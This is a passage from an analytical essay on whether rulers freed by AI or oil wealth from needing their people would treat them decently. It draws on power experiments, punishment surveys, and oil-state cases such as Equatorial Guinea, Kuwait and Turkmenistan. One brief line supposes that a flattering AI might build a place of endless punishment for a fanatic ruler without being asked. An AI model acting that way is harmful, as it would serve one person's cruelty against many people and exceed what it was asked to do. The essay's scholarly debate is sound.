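Situations can bring out cruelty too. In *The destructive nature of power without status*, Fast, Halevy and Galinsky (2012) gave 213 students roles in an imaginary consulting firm. Some were "Idea Producers", a role that other students supposedly admired. The rest were "Workers", who checked for typos and whom other students supposedly looked down on. Everyone then chose tasks that a partner would have to do to enter a draw for $50. Half of the tasks were fairly harmless, such as telling a joke, and half were demeaning, such as barking like a dog or saying "I am filthy" five times.

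Fast and colleagues also varied power. Some students had complete control over the partner's entry in the draw. Others could also set tasks, but the partner could remove them from the draw if he disliked their choices. Powerful Workers picked an average of 1.12 demeaning tasks out of five, compared with 0.67 for powerful Idea Producers. Among students whom the partner could remove, low status made no clear difference.

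This last result counts against the view that rulers are cruel because they are afraid. The students with a grievance were meaner only when they had no reason to fear their victims. A ruler whom everyone respected would resemble the Idea Producer, but the worrying case is a dictator who has complete control and knows that his people despise him.

The difference was only about half a task per student, and most students in every group chose mild tasks or only a few demeaning ones. It is also unclear whether anyone has successfully repeated the experiment. FORRT's *Power and Perspectives Not Taken* lists a failed attempt to confirm a related finding, that power makes people worse at seeing things from another person's point of view. In the social and behavioural sciences, only around half of published findings hold up when repeated, and the effects usually shrink a great deal. The experiment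 is a reason to take wounded pride seriously, but it doesn't show how a head of state would behave.

### Punishment as a duty

A ruler can be kind to his family, dislike the sight of blood and still believe that millions of people deserve to suffer. Althaus co-wrote a more recent essay on this danger, *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, which describes fanatics as people who are absolutely certain of their beliefs, divide humanity into good and evil, and will use any means to win. Unlike ordinary egoists, they may give up money or their own lives for the cause, so having everything they want for themselves wouldn't necessarily satisfy them.

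The essay counts fanaticism as a major cause of eight of the ten worst atrocities since 1800, including the Holocaust and Stalin's killings. This is good evidence that ideology can lead to killing on a huge scale, but weaker evidence about how a ruler with nothing to fear would act. Most of these regimes were fighting wars or imagined enemies everywhere, which makes it hard to separate ideology from fear. The Holocaust is the most telling example because the Nazis murdered Jewish workers whose labour they badly needed, though they also believed, absurdly, that Jews were a deadly threat to Germany.

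Althaus and his co-authors also surveyed 3,082 adults in six countries to find out how many would want endless punishment, and analysed the 1,084 who met their inclusion criteria. One question was whether we should create hell, if it didn't exist, to punish evil people with extreme suffering forever. To count as a serious supporter, a person had to agree, separately choose "forever" as the right length of punishment for the worst people, and say that at least 1% of humanity (about 83 million people) deserved it.

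In the United States, Britain and Pakistan, 11–14% of respondents passed all three tests, compared with 19–25% in China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey. Support for creating hell correlated modestly with sadism (0.25) and with several measures of fanaticism (0.26 to 0.37).

Many participants contradicted themselves from one question to the next, which is why the researchers required three matching answers. They recruited people online, some of whom may have rushed through to earn more per hour, and the translations may have differed slightly in meaning. The questions were also about an imaginary place, where "forever" is easy to say. But even if nine-tenths of the supporters didn't mean it, more than 1% would remain in every country. The differences between countries don't simply track how religious they are, since respondents in mostly secular China were more punitive than those in Pakistan.

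No serious theologian seems to have proposed that people should build hell, and most believers would think it blasphemous to take over God's judgement. The essay suggests that a fanatic might do it anyway to make his scriptures come true. A flattering AI might arrange it for him without being asked. Both ideas are speculative. A more ordinary worry is that a ruler would see a prison for heretics as a moral achievement and feel no guilt that might lead him to close it. In the discussion of *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, one comment contrasts such a ruler with a "pure conqueror", who wants territory and has no particular reason to make anyone suffer forever.

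### Whether cruel rulers would change their minds

A fanatic's hatred often rests on false beliefs, so knowledge might end it. A LessWrong user considered this possibility in May 2026, in a reply to Habryka's essay on Putin. The user imagined Hitler gaining both perfect knowledge and the power to edit his own mind. If he gained the knowledge first, he would learn that Jews had not caused the troubles he blamed on them, and might drop his antisemitism out of embarrassment. If he gained the power to edit his mind first, he might protect his hatred from anything he learned later.

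One commenter objected that if Hitler hated Jews only because he thought they caused Germany's problems, he would have no reason to keep hating them after learning that the hatred didn't help solve those problems. The user replied that Hitler might still enjoy feeling superior to somebody. Another commenter pointed out that a religious ruler might fix his beliefs on purpose, so that he could never lose his faith. This seems quite plausible, because many religions treat doubt as a temptation to resist.

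Sadists, unlike fanatics, needn't be mistaken about anything. Some people dislike their own cruel urges and would get rid of them if they could, which advanced AI might make possible. Others see compassion as a weakness. The LessWrong user thought people who don't care about others would see no reason to make themselves care, and guessed that 5–50% of humanity would keep hurting people even when completely secure. Herd's range for a very bad ruler was 1–10%. Neither range comes from data, and the gap between them mostly reflects different impressions of human nature.

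### Whether the climb to power favours cruelty

The same reply argued that cruel people are more common at the top than elsewhere, because ambitious politicians will often have to choose between hurting someone and missing a chance, and kind people will miss more chances. Habryka's supporters answer that this selects for people who are *willing* to hurt others, not necessarily for people who enjoy it. One commenter said that baseball players have to run, but that people who love running aren't necessarily the best at baseball.

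Another replied that people who love running practise it more and so probably have a slight advantage. The first commenter thought these people would do better to practise batting. In politics, a sadist may waste money and effort crushing a rival he could have bought off, and may find it harder to keep allies. Someone who wants only power would spend more wisely. The first commenter did accept that sadists might be more attracted to powerful jobs.

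Small advantages could greatly change the share of sadists among rulers because a political career has many steps. If 1% of people are sadists, a politician must win ten promotions to reach the top, and sadists are 10% more likely than others to win each promotion, they will make up about 2.6% of those who get there. If they are 27% more likely, the share rises to about 10%. But if their cruelty makes them 10% less likely to win each promotion, it falls to 0.35%. The dispute is therefore about whether enjoying cruelty helps or hurts a politician at a typical step, which nobody has measured.

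The available data are mostly about ruthlessness. Candidates for German state parliaments scored 0.5 to 0.7 points higher than German students on a short dark-factor questionnaire scored from 1 to 5. The analysis that found psychopathy in 4.5% of adults found it in 12.9% of people in some professional groups, such as managers. These results support the claim that people willing to harm others do well. They provide little evidence about whether such people enjoy causing harm, so they don't undermine Habryka's distinction.

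The history of dictators doesn't settle whether some rulers want others to suffer, either. People usually call Stalin a sadist because of what he did, but Habryka explains those same acts by the need to stay in power. People can also gain power without competing much for it. Saddam Hussein put his son Uday in charge of Iraqi sport, and former players said that Uday had them beaten and jailed after defeats. A person who gained power through an AI company would have faced different rivals from a revolutionary or a general, so past dictators may be a poor guide to that person's character.

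### Cruelty without accomplices

Even Saltykova needed other people. Her grooms did much of the flogging, and she had to bribe officials to ignore complaints. In 1762 two of her serfs managed to get a petition to the new empress, Catherine the Great. One of them, Yermolai Ilyin, had lost three wives to Saltykova's violence. Catherine had Saltykova arrested, and she spent the rest of her life in confinement. A ruler who used machines for the flogging would have no grooms who might testify, and there would be no empress above him who could have him arrested.

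Accomplices can also turn on a cruel ruler. Roman historians say that the emperor Caligula amused himself by making Cassius Chaerea, an officer of his guard, use humiliating passwords. Chaerea helped stab him to death in AD 41. Pointless cruelty was dangerous for Caligula because the armed men around him could resent it, a danger he would not have faced with robot guards.

The need for accomplices doesn't protect people much, though, because most people obey and a determined ruler can usually find enough who will. In *Ordinary Men* (1992), the historian Christopher Browning described a battalion of German reserve policemen whose commander let them opt out before they shot the Jews of Józefów, a Polish village, in July 1942. Only about a dozen of nearly 500 accepted at once, though others dropped out after the killing began.

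A person who wants others to suffer has had to find, pay and trust helpers, which has limited what he could do without a state. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* suggests that advanced AI could remove this limit, so that a single fanatic could cause enormous suffering without governing a country. AI could also keep victims alive who would once have escaped by dying.

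## What oil-rich rulers have provided to their people

Quite a few rulers have had enough oil money to do without taxpayers, though none yet has machines that can replace the people who help him rule. If rulers abandon people they do not need, oil-rich rulers should spend very little on health, schools and incomes. They should spend generously if rulers treat people decently when doing so takes little of their wealth. There are examples of both among oil-rich rulers.

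### Equatorial Guinea before oil

When Equatorial Guinea, a small country in central Africa, became independent from Spain in 1968, its economy depended on cocoa and coffee, and its large plantations relied mostly on Nigerian labourers. Human Rights Watch's *"Manna From Heaven"?* (2017) describes how the first president, Francisco Macías Nguema, called himself the "Unique Miracle", closed the newspapers, outlawed private schools and banned the word "intellectual". After a coup attempt in 1969, his government regularly arrested, tortured and killed people it suspected of disloyalty, most of them politicians or educated people. By 1979 a third of the country's 300,000 people had gone into exile, and the government had probably killed at least 20,000 others.

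Macías had no oil and needed people to grow the cocoa, but this didn't protect them. When the Nigerian workers left to escape the violence, he forced citizens to work on the plantations in their place. The economy collapsed anyway, and he kept what remained of the state's money at his house. In August 1979 his nephew Teodoro Obiang, the vice-minister of the armed forces, overthrew him and has ruled ever since.

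### Equatorial Guinea with oil

Oil production began in 1991, and a much bigger field opened a few years later. The economy grew from $132 million, or $330 a head, to $19 billion in 2012, or about $24,000 a head. The per-head figures are shaky because estimates of the population have ranged from half a million to almost two million. The oil lay under the sea and foreign companies pumped it, so Obiang needed hardly any of his subjects to collect the money. Between 2009 and 2013 the government took in about $4 billion a year from oil and gas, and only $400 million from taxes and everything else.

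Equatorial Guinea's government spent very little of its oil money on its people. About 3% of the budget went to health and 2% to education in 2008, and about 2% and 3% in 2011. The IMF compared the country with about 45 others at a similar level of income. Those countries spent an average of around 14% on each, and none spent less than 5% on either. In Equatorial Guinea, about 80% of the budget went to construction.

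Vaccination is probably the best test of whether decency follows when it is cheap. In the 1990s UNICEF, the UN's children's fund, supported a programme that vaccinated more than 80% of children against polio and against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough. When the oil money arrived, UNICEF stopped paying and expected the government to take over. It didn't, and by 2000 the rates had fallen to around 40%. Suppose a full set of vaccines costs $100 per child, which is on the high side, and 55,000 children are born each year. Vaccinating all of them would cost

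$100 × 55,000 = $5.5 million

or about 0.1% of what the government spent in 2011. Macías had left the country with few nurses and officials, which could excuse a good deal, but the programme had been working before the government dropped it.

Obiang spent some of the money in ways that could enrich him. Human Rights Watch collected evidence that he, his family and senior officials owned stakes in firms that won public building contracts, and American diplomats alleged in a leaked cable that he and his wife partly owned the only company that imported cement. They could therefore profit immediately from building a road, but not from paying a nurse. This fits Olson's reasoning about why a ruler invests, except that Obiang profited from the spending itself rather than from what it helped people produce.

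The grandest project was Oyala, a new capital in the jungle with a planned cost of $8 billion. Equatorial Guinea already had government buildings in two cities, but both are on the coast, and Obiang told the BBC in 2012 that this left him open to a coup. He also built two modern hospitals that most people couldn't afford. Public hospitals regularly turned away patients who couldn't pay in advance, and a doctor said that people in critical condition died if they had no money.

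This was mostly neglect, and many families still had fields. But in the 1980s, the World Bank's offer of loans to revive cocoa farming made the land worth taking, and the government nationalised the best farms and handed them to members of the elite, including the president.

### Whether more children died

Child deaths in Equatorial Guinea fell throughout the oil boom. The latest UN estimates, in UNICEF's *Equatorial Guinea*, put deaths of children under five at 177 per 1,000 births in 1990 and 123 in 2007. In 2009 Human Rights Watch reported that the rate had risen over the same period, from 170 to 206, which would count heavily against Obiang if it were true, but the UN has since revised its estimates.

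Child deaths also fell in countries without oil. The table compares Equatorial Guinea with the average for sub-Saharan Africa. That average comes from the *UNIGME Child Mortality Report 2025* (2026), by the UN group that estimates child deaths.

| Deaths before age five per 1,000 births | 1990 | 2000 | 2010 | 2015 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equatorial Guinea | 177 | 155 | 109 | 92 | 68 |
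| Sub-Saharan Africa | 181 | 152 | 98 | 86 | 72 |

In 2010, when the country was near the height of its wealth, its children died at a slightly higher rate than children in the region as a whole. Since then, their death rate has been slightly lower than the region's. The estimates rest on few surveys, so these small differences mean little, but a country several times richer than its neighbours ought to have done far better than them. Deaths of mothers in childbirth did fall much faster than elsewhere in the region. The record is still bad because the government could easily have given help and mostly didn't, but people did not become worse off than before.

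Equatorial Guinea's oil is now running out. The economy is smaller than it was in 2005, according to the IMF's *Republic of Equatorial Guinea* (2026). The World Bank's *From Wealth to Inclusion* (2025), the first full study of poverty there, found that nearly half the population is poor by the national standard. The Bank's *Country Economic Memorandum report on Equatorial Guinea 2025* puts public spending on education at 0.9% of the economy, compared with 4.1% in sub-Saharan Africa.

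There are some signs of improvement. UNICEF's latest figure for full vaccination against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough is 78%. The World Bank's *Equatorial Guinea Economic Update 2025* reports that adults' average schooling rose from 5.9 years in 2019 to about 8 in 2022. Better data probably explain much of that rise, since the average can hardly have grown by two years in such a short time.

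### The Gulf states

Kuwaitis, by contrast, get free health care and free schooling up to university. About four-fifths of those with jobs work for the government, often for good pay and short hours. The state offers married couples interest-free loans to build a house and sells electricity far below cost. In 2011, as revolts spread through other Arab countries, it gave every citizen a thousand dinars. Fewer than ten children in 1,000 die before they are five. Qatar and the United Arab Emirates treat their citizens at least as well.

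Like Obiang, these rulers don't need their citizens' taxes, and the quality of the schooling suggests they don't much need their citizens' skills either. In 2020 the World Bank estimated that a child in Kuwait could expect about 12 years of school but would learn only as much as good schools teach in seven or eight. A ruler investing in his workforce would presumably care about this. Kuwait's government provides schooling more as a benefit than as an investment, as we would expect if Olson's condition fails and something else pays for the schools.

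One difference from Equatorial Guinea is that Qatar had far more money per citizen. *Is Oil Wealth Good or Bad for Private Sector Development?* (Cammett, Diwan and Leber, 2019) puts Qatar's income from oil and gas at over $30,000 a head in 2014. This seems to count all residents, and only about one in eight was a citizen, so there was something like $240,000 for each Qatari. Obiang's government had perhaps $4,000 for each of its people. It is easier to be generous with $240,000, but $4,000 is plenty for vaccines and primary schools, so the amount can't be the whole explanation.

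How oil-rich rulers treat their people probably also depends on the country's history before oil. Kuwait's ruling family once lived partly on money from pearl merchants, who expected a say in government in return. In *Oil and Politics in the Gulf* (1990), the political scientist Jill Crystal argued that oil let the rulers give the merchants wealth in exchange for staying out of politics. The ruling family then spread money more widely to win allies among everyone else. Before Equatorial Guinea had any oil to share, Macías had killed or driven out most of the people who might have struck a similar bargain with the ruler, which may have made the later neglect easier.

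Character seems to matter too. Abu Dhabi began exporting oil in 1962 under Sheikh Shakhbut, who distrusted banks and hated spending. He built so little that in 1966 his family, with British help, replaced him with his brother Zayed, who gave people houses, schools and hospitals. The brothers had the same upbringing, oil and few thousand subjects. Zayed had a selfish reason to be generous, since he had just watched his brother lose power for his stinginess. But he had already spent years using what little money he had to help his people as governor of the oasis of Al Ain.

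### Turkmenistan's hospitals

Saparmurat Niyazov ruled Turkmenistan, a Central Asian country with enormous reserves of natural gas, from before its independence in 1991 until he died in 2006. He named months of the year after himself and his mother, and put up a golden statue of himself that turned to face the sun. In 2004 he dismissed about 15,000 nurses, midwives and other health workers, and replaced many of them with army conscripts. A year later he ordered the hospitals outside the capital, Ashgabat, to close, saying that sick people could travel there, though for some villagers it was hundreds of kilometres away. It is unclear how many hospitals actually closed, because the government hid its health data.

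He also shortened schooling, and early in 2006 he cut or stopped the pensions of many old people. He had the money to pay for all these things. In *It's a Gas* (2006), the campaign group Global Witness reported that he kept billions of dollars of gas income outside the national budget, much of it in a German bank.

Niyazov came closer to abandoning his people than Obiang ever did, because he took away the Soviet-built clinics they had relied on. But his government still valued people whose work it could sell, and it made public employees and schoolchildren pick cotton.

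However, Niyazov also gave every household free gas, electricity and water. Gas cost him almost nothing because the country had more than its pipelines could carry, whereas nurses needed wages every month. One could take this as evidence for the cheap-decency view, since even a ruler like him might hand out medicine if AI made it as cheap to provide as gas was in Turkmenistan. But he could easily have afforded the nurses. His gifts suggest that he put some small value on his people's comfort, or on their gratitude, but very little on whether they lived.

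His successor, Gurbanguly Berdimuhamedow, was also a dictator who relied on the same gas, but he restored the pensions and the lost year of school in 2007. The clinics and pensions therefore seem to have depended a good deal on one man's whims.

### Studies of many countries

Individual countries can be found to support either view, and studies of many countries also disagree. *Oil, Growth, and Health* (Cotet and Tsui, 2013) found no robust evidence that oil harmed long-run economic growth, and some evidence that it improved health. *The Resource Curse and Child Mortality* (Wigley, 2017) followed 167 countries from 1961 to 2011 and found that countries with little petroleum did more to reduce the deaths of young children than countries with a lot. Wigley's explanation, which is also Drago and Laine's worry, is that a government that lives on oil has less reason to keep its people healthy.

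Part of the disagreement is about how to measure oil wealth. Cotet and Tsui used data on oil discoveries, which depend largely on geology. Many other studies use oil's share of the economy, which can be high simply because a bad government has ruined the rest of the economy. In that case, oil appears to have caused harm that the government had already done.

Measures of spending have a similar problem. Lara Cockx and Nathalie Francken, in *Natural Resources: A Curse on Education Spending?* (2016), found that countries which depend more on natural resources spend a smaller share of their economies on education. Suppose a country with a $10 billion economy spends 4% of it, or $400 million, on schools. If it finds oil, its economy doubles to $20 billion, and the government raises school spending by half to $600 million, the share falls to 3% even though total spending on schools has risen. The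 average result is therefore less gloomy than it looks, but this doesn't excuse Equatorial Guinea, where the sums were tiny by any measure.

Comparisons within a single country avoid many of these difficulties. The best recent one is the economist Luis Martínez's *Natural Resource Rents, Local Taxes, and Government Performance* (2023), which studied towns in Colombia. Some towns collected more property tax after the government revalued their land, and some received more oil royalties when the world price rose. Martínez found that extra tax money improved schools, health care and water supplies much more than extra royalties did. The extra royalties also led to more disciplinary cases against local officials.

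This is good evidence that the source of a government's money affects how well it looks after people, since the laws and the national government were the same everywhere. But the mayors were elected and the schools stayed open, so it suggests only that rents make governments careless, a much weaker claim than that rents lead them to abandon people.

### A U-shaped pattern

Cammett and colleagues offer one explanation of why oil states differ so much. They argue that dictators with very little oil or a great deal of it do more to support private business, by respecting property and enforcing contracts, than those in between.

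A ruler with little oil needs private firms for revenue. A ruler with a moderate amount, as in Algeria or Iraq, can manage without them. He keeps them weak because they might fund an uprising, and ordinary people there are poor enough to gain from one. In Qatar, oil money has already made the people rich. They and the firms that sell to them would risk a lot by rebelling, so the ruler can let business grow.

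The evidence for this is weaker than the neat curve suggests. Cammett and colleagues compare measures of governance across Middle Eastern countries, but they say they fitted their mathematical model to illustrate the argument, not to prove it. Their argument is about property rights, and a ruler could protect a shopkeeper's lease while leaving a village without a clinic.

In this account, rulers share oil money in proportion to how much trouble each group could cause. Qataris do well because there is a lot to share and the ruler wants to keep them quiet. If it is right, the Gulf is not proof that rich rulers are kind, and rulers would share nothing with groups that could cause no trouble, however much oil there was.

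### Why averages hide the split

Suppose there are only two oil states. One uses its money to save 30 more children per 1,000 than a similar country without oil would. In the other, the government is so corrupt that 30 more per 1,000 die. A researcher could truthfully report that the average effect of oil on child deaths is zero, even though the effect is large in both countries.

Most studies also count each country once, whatever its size, so Qatar, with perhaps 400,000 citizens, counts as much as Nigeria, with well over 200 million people. Nigeria has exported oil since the 1950s, yet roughly one child in ten there dies before the age of five. Conditions for the average person in an oil state are a good deal closer to Nigeria's than to Qatar's. Many of Nigeria's problems have causes other than oil, but oil has not solved them.

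For the same reason, an average is little help in predicting how a future ruler with AI would behave. His subjects would get one ruler, not the average of Norway, Kuwait and Equatorial Guinea, and oil-rich rulers have differed very widely in what they have done.

### Who the generous states leave out

Most people who live in the Gulf states never receive the benefits that citizens do. Foreigners make up more than two-thirds of Kuwait's residents and nearly nine-tenths of those in Qatar and the Emirates. They build towers, clean houses and staff hospitals. Many earn several times what they could at home, but their right to stay usually depends on having an employer, so they have to leave when the work stops. A great many left in 2020, when the pandemic closed building sites.

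The Gulf rulers therefore send people they no longer need back to their home countries. A ruler whose machines had replaced his own citizens could not do this, because the citizens would have no other country to return to.

Kuwait also has more than 90,000 stateless people, known as bidun, from the Arabic for "without". Many belong to tribes that lived across the region before it had borders. The nationality law of 1959 gave full citizenship to people whose families had settled in Kuwait before 1920. Town-dwellers could prove this with deeds and birth certificates, but herders often had no papers. For decades the state still employed bidun, who filled much of the army and police, but their service did not earn them citizenship. After Iraq invaded in 1990, the government came to suspect them of disloyalty, dismissed most of them and took few back.

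A rentier state that is generous to its citizens might still restrict who can be one, because each new citizen takes a share of the rent without adding to it. In a country that lives on taxes, a new citizen also brings in revenue. If a government divides $100 billion of rent equally among 1.5 million citizens, each gets about $67,000. If it strips 300,000 of them of citizenship, the total stays the same and each remaining citizen gets about $83,000, a quarter more. A government living on income from AI would have the same incentive.

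### Kuwait's withdrawal of citizenship

Since March 2024, Kuwait has been stripping people of citizenship on a scale that few countries have attempted. New Lines Magazine's *Kuwait Is Stripping Its People of Citizenship at an Unprecedented Rate* cites a count of 71,059 people, or 4.6% of all citizens, by 15 April 2026. The count comes from the Newsroom Initiative, an independent group that goes through the official gazette. The government listed another 2,192 people that June, according to The National's *Kuwait revokes citizenship of more than 2000 people in latest crackdown* (2026). The National also reported that 415 people, including a billionaire, lost their citizenship in October. The Arab Times' *Kuwait Revokes Citizenship of 33 Individuals* (2026) covers the latest decree, from 6 December.

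These announcements bring the total to about 73,700, and there have probably been others. Many wives, children and grandchildren held their citizenship through a person on the list. An anonymous Kuwaiti academic guessed that 250,000 to 300,000 people would lose it once they are included, or between a sixth and a fifth of citizens. The bne IntelliNews article *Kuwait citizenship purge tops 50,000 as new decree tightens revocation rules* (2026) gives a much lower official figure of just over 50,000.

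The government says it is taking citizenship from people who forged their papers or secretly held a second nationality, which Kuwait forbids. Some surely did. One shepherd told an acquaintance that he had bought citizenship from an official for three sheep, and was given another man's file with his own photograph on it. But New Lines found that most of those affected had become citizens legally. In two months around the start of 2025, the government took citizenship from 31,703 women who had given up other nationalities to take that of their Kuwaiti husbands. It also took citizenship from a famous singer and an actor whom it had honoured for exceptional service. The interior minister explained that artists had already been paid for their work.

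In *Revised nationality legislation violates basic human rights requirements*, a report for the Gulf Centre for Human Rights, Stockwood (2026) lists bank accounts, schooling, health care, jobs and pensions among the things people lose when their identity papers stop being valid. They have about a year to find another nationality, which is practically impossible for somebody whose grandfather was the last person in the family to have one. New Lines interviewed a mother who had been living on a state allowance, has a child with special needs, and now faces being unable to pay her rent. The government has let some foreign-born wives keep their jobs and certain benefits, but one minister said this applied only to women with a clean security file.

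There isn't much evidence that Kuwait revoked people's citizenship mainly to save money, although some nationalists have long complained that outsiders were stealing the country's wealth. The emir has talked mostly about purity and native Kuwaitis. Naturalised Bedouin and their children had also become the largest part of the parliamentary opposition, and he dissolved parliament in May 2024, just as the campaign was starting. The Gulf Centre for Human Rights' *Authorities continue to use nationality as a political weapon against dissidents* (2026) reports that in July 2026 he revoked the citizenship of five activists who were living in exile.

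Fear explains some of this, but it doesn't explain the treatment of the 31,703 wives very well, since they posed little threat to the emir's rule. They seem to have lost their citizenship because the new emir had a narrower idea of who his people were. The state looks after Kuwaitis very well, but the emir can decide who counts as Kuwaiti. This is a serious problem for the view that rulers will be decent when decency costs them little, because Kuwait could easily afford to support these women and had done so for years, and its rulers are far from being monsters.

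### How far oil resembles AI

An AI ruler might have much more money per person than Obiang had, so on money alone the Gulf states are a better guide to what he would provide. If machines did all the work and the world produced as much as it does now, its ruler would have $128 trillion for 8.3 billion people, or about $15,000 each. That is roughly half of Qatar's oil income per resident in 2014 and nearly four times Equatorial Guinea's. With further growth, he would soon have more per person than any emir.

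But oil rulers depend on foreigners in ways that an AI ruler might not. They have to sell their oil abroad and import nearly everything else. After an American-led coalition drove the Iraqis out of Kuwait in 1991, senior members of Kuwait's ruling family decided that wider political rights would improve the country's standing if it ever needed rescuing again. The children of naturalised citizens gained the right to vote and stand for parliament in 1994, and women did in 2005. Even Obiang's government recently met a target for social spending and made school buses free, while the IMF was monitoring it and the government was hoping for a loan.

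Foreign lenders and buyers have only limited influence over how oil-rich rulers treat their people, because buyers usually care more about the oil. In 2006, while American companies were pumping most of Equatorial Guinea's oil, Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice called its president, Teodoro Obiang, "a good friend". Still, a ruler whose machines made everything at home could ignore foreign lenders and buyers completely.

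Oil-rich rulers also need some of their subjects. Foreign engineers can run the wells, but Gulf rulers rely on their own relatives and tribes for the most sensitive posts, such as guarding the palace. Those people have extended families who want jobs and clinics. This may be one of the main ways in which oil money reaches ordinary citizens, and it would be lost if robots replaced the guards.

Finally, every oil ruler has had rivals. In 2004 a group of mercenaries set out to overthrow Obiang, but police arrested them in Zimbabwe. He spent billions on a safer capital rather than becoming more generous to his people. In Abu Dhabi, rivalry did lead to more generosity, because the ruling family could replace Shakhbut with Zayed. If Shakhbut had owned an army of machines that obeyed only him, he could have kept his money and his throne until he died in 1989.

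## Whether oil-rich rulers repress more

Some oil-rich rulers spent almost nothing on nurses and vaccines, partly because they didn't need healthy taxpayers. Oil might also make it cheaper for a ruler to hurt people, since imprisoning people who pay no taxes doesn't reduce his tax revenue.

### Oil, armies and dictatorship

Ross suggested in 2001 that oil states are seldom democracies partly because of a "repression effect". People there may want democracy as much as anyone else, but oil gives the government more money for soldiers and police who can stop them from getting it. In the Republic of Congo, for example, an oil boom in the 1990s helped the government build up its army and train a special presidential guard.

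Ross tested the idea using data from 1985 to 1995 on about a hundred countries. Countries that relied more on oil exports spent a larger share of their income on the military, but they didn't have a larger share of their workers in the armed forces. Countries that exported other minerals spent less on the military. When Ross controlled for military spending, the link between oil and dictatorship weakened by only 6%, so repression seems to explain at most a small part of it.

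Military budgets are also a poor measure of how governments treat their people. Iran and Iraq were at war until 1988, and Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990, so oil states in the region had good reasons besides controlling protesters to buy weapons. Ross checked whether ethnic tension explained the spending and found that it didn't.

Another problem is that countries differ in many ways besides oil, and any of these differences could explain why Saudi Arabia's politics are unlike Sweden's. Researchers often deal with this by comparing each country only with itself in other years, a method known as country fixed effects. When Ross did so, oil no longer had a statistically significant effect on democracy. This makes his result less certain but doesn't refute it, because if a country had oil throughout the period, comparing its own years can't reveal what it would have been like without oil.

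Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo extended the method much further back in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011) and found no sign that oil made countries less democratic. Jørgen Juel Andersen and Ross replied in *The Big Oil Change* (2014) that oil began to protect dictators only after the 1970s, when governments took control of the industry from foreign companies and started keeping most of the money. If they are right, oil helps dictators by freeing them from needing their people, which it can't do while someone else gets the profits.

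### Killing, torture and imprisonment in 141 countries

DeMeritt and Young (2013), in *A political economy of human rights*, studied killing, torture, disappearance and political imprisonment by governments in 141 countries from 1977 to 1999. They used an index that gives a country 0 points for each kind of abuse if there were no cases that year, 1 if there were some and 2 if there were many, so scores run from 0 to 8. A government that often tortured people and occasionally killed, abducted and jailed its opponents would score 5.

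DeMeritt and Young begin with what abuse costs the treasury. A dead man pays no taxes and a prisoner pays hardly any. People who see their neighbours disappear may also decide that the state isn't treating them fairly and become less willing to pay. Suppose a government takes 30% of what people earn, and jails 10,000 people who would each have earned $5,000 a year. It loses

0.30 × $5,000 × 10,000 = $15 million a year

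in addition to the expense of running the prisons. A government that lives on oil and collects no taxes loses none of this, so repression is cheaper for it.

Oil states might be more violent for reasons other than oil. DeMeritt and Young therefore controlled for how democratic, rich, populous and mountainous each country was, how secure its leader was, whether it was at war, how badly its government had behaved the year before, and how much dissent it faced, counted in riots, assassinations and guerrilla attacks. They measured oil first by whether fuel brought in more than a third of a country's export earnings, and then by the value of its oil and gas per person after extraction costs. The table shows by how many percentage points each measure changed the chance of a given score in an otherwise typical country.

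| Abuse score | Becoming an oil exporter | Going from the lowest to the highest fuel income per person |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (none) | −1.4 | −3.0 |
| 1 | −4.5 | −11.0 |
| 2 | −5.8 | −20.6 |
| 3 | no clear change | no clear change |
| 4 | +6.2 | no clear change |
| 5 | +2.8 | +17.2 |
| 6 | +1.0 | +11.9 |
| 7 | +0.4 | +8.0 |
| 8 (worst) | +0.1 | +3.7 |

Oil mostly moves countries from low repression scores to middling ones. DeMeritt and Young think this is because oil protects rulers only from the immediate consequences of abuse. Very harsh repression can still provoke a rebellion later, which gives oil-rich rulers a reason to stop short of it. If that is correct, fear gives rulers reasons both to repress people and to hold back, and a ruler with nothing to fear would have neither.

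However, the pattern may partly result from the statistical method, which assumes that oil has a single effect across the whole scale. A typical country starts well below the maximum of 8, so such an effect will often raise its score to 4 or 5 but rarely to 8, whatever its ruler's motives. The index also measures massacres poorly, because a government that kills fifty people in a year gets the same score for killing as one that kills fifty thousand.

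The 17.2 points come from an extreme comparison. The highest fuel incomes per person belong to small Gulf monarchies such as Qatar, whose government rarely killed opponents or made them disappear in those years. The figure reflects a trend across all 141 countries, which the richest ones didn't necessarily follow. The Middle East and North Africa also have a lot of both oil and repression. When DeMeritt and Young allowed for this, higher fuel income was still associated with more abuse on all three measures they tried, but the link was statistically significant on only one. Being an oil exporter remained significant on all three.

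The analysis didn't use country fixed effects, so lasting differences between countries could explain some of the result, though controlling for the previous year's abuse should have picked up part of these differences. The data end in 1999, before most governments could track people through their phones.

DeMeritt and Young found in all their main tests that governments abused people more when they faced violent dissent or war, even after allowing for oil. The evidence about leaders' job security was weaker. Insecure leaders generally seemed more abusive, but the effect was statistically significant in only two of six tests.

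### What later studies found

Nahapetyan (2021), in *Determinants of State Repression*, used data on more countries and years and also found that resource wealth goes with more abuse. Greater political rights didn't help unless a country reached the level of a liberal democracy. The effect was strongest in dictatorships run by one man or by the army. Those run by a dominant party tended to avoid it, perhaps because a party has to keep members across the country reasonably content.

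A comparison of 88 dictatorships between 1981 and 2006, using country fixed effects, found no clear link between oil income per person and abuse. The estimate was imprecise, so a moderate effect is still possible. Unrest had a much clearer effect. Dictators responded to peaceful protest mainly with force, and to violent uprisings with both force and more public spending. Those with more oil spent more than the others when unrest was mild, but this difference disappeared as unrest grew. Higher spending did not lead to less abuse.

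Arezki and Brückner (2009), in *Oil Rents, Corruption, and State Stability*, followed 31 oil exporters from 1992 to 2005 and found that when oil brought in more money, political rights got worse but civil liberties improved. They used changes in the price each country got for its oil, which depends on the world market and the quality of the oil. A government can do little about either, so its own behaviour is unlikely to have caused the price changes.

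Arezki and Brückner think that rulers try harder to keep power when they have more money to lose, and allow people more personal freedom to keep them from fighting for a share. They found these effects only where the state had a large part in producing the oil, which again suggests that it matters who gets the money.

The press seems to be an exception. Georgy Egorov, Sergei Guriev and Konstantin Sonin found in *Why Resource-Poor Dictators Allow Freer Media* (2009) that dictators with more oil allow less press freedom. A dictator who depends on a productive economy needs to know which of his officials are lazy or corrupt, and he can learn this from a free press. A dictator with oil can put up with bad officials. AI that monitored officials could also remove this reason for allowing a free press.

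It is plausible that oil makes governments kill and torture more, but the evidence is not strong. There is much better evidence that governments become more violent when people challenge them, as Davenport's law predicts.

### Making it harder to organise

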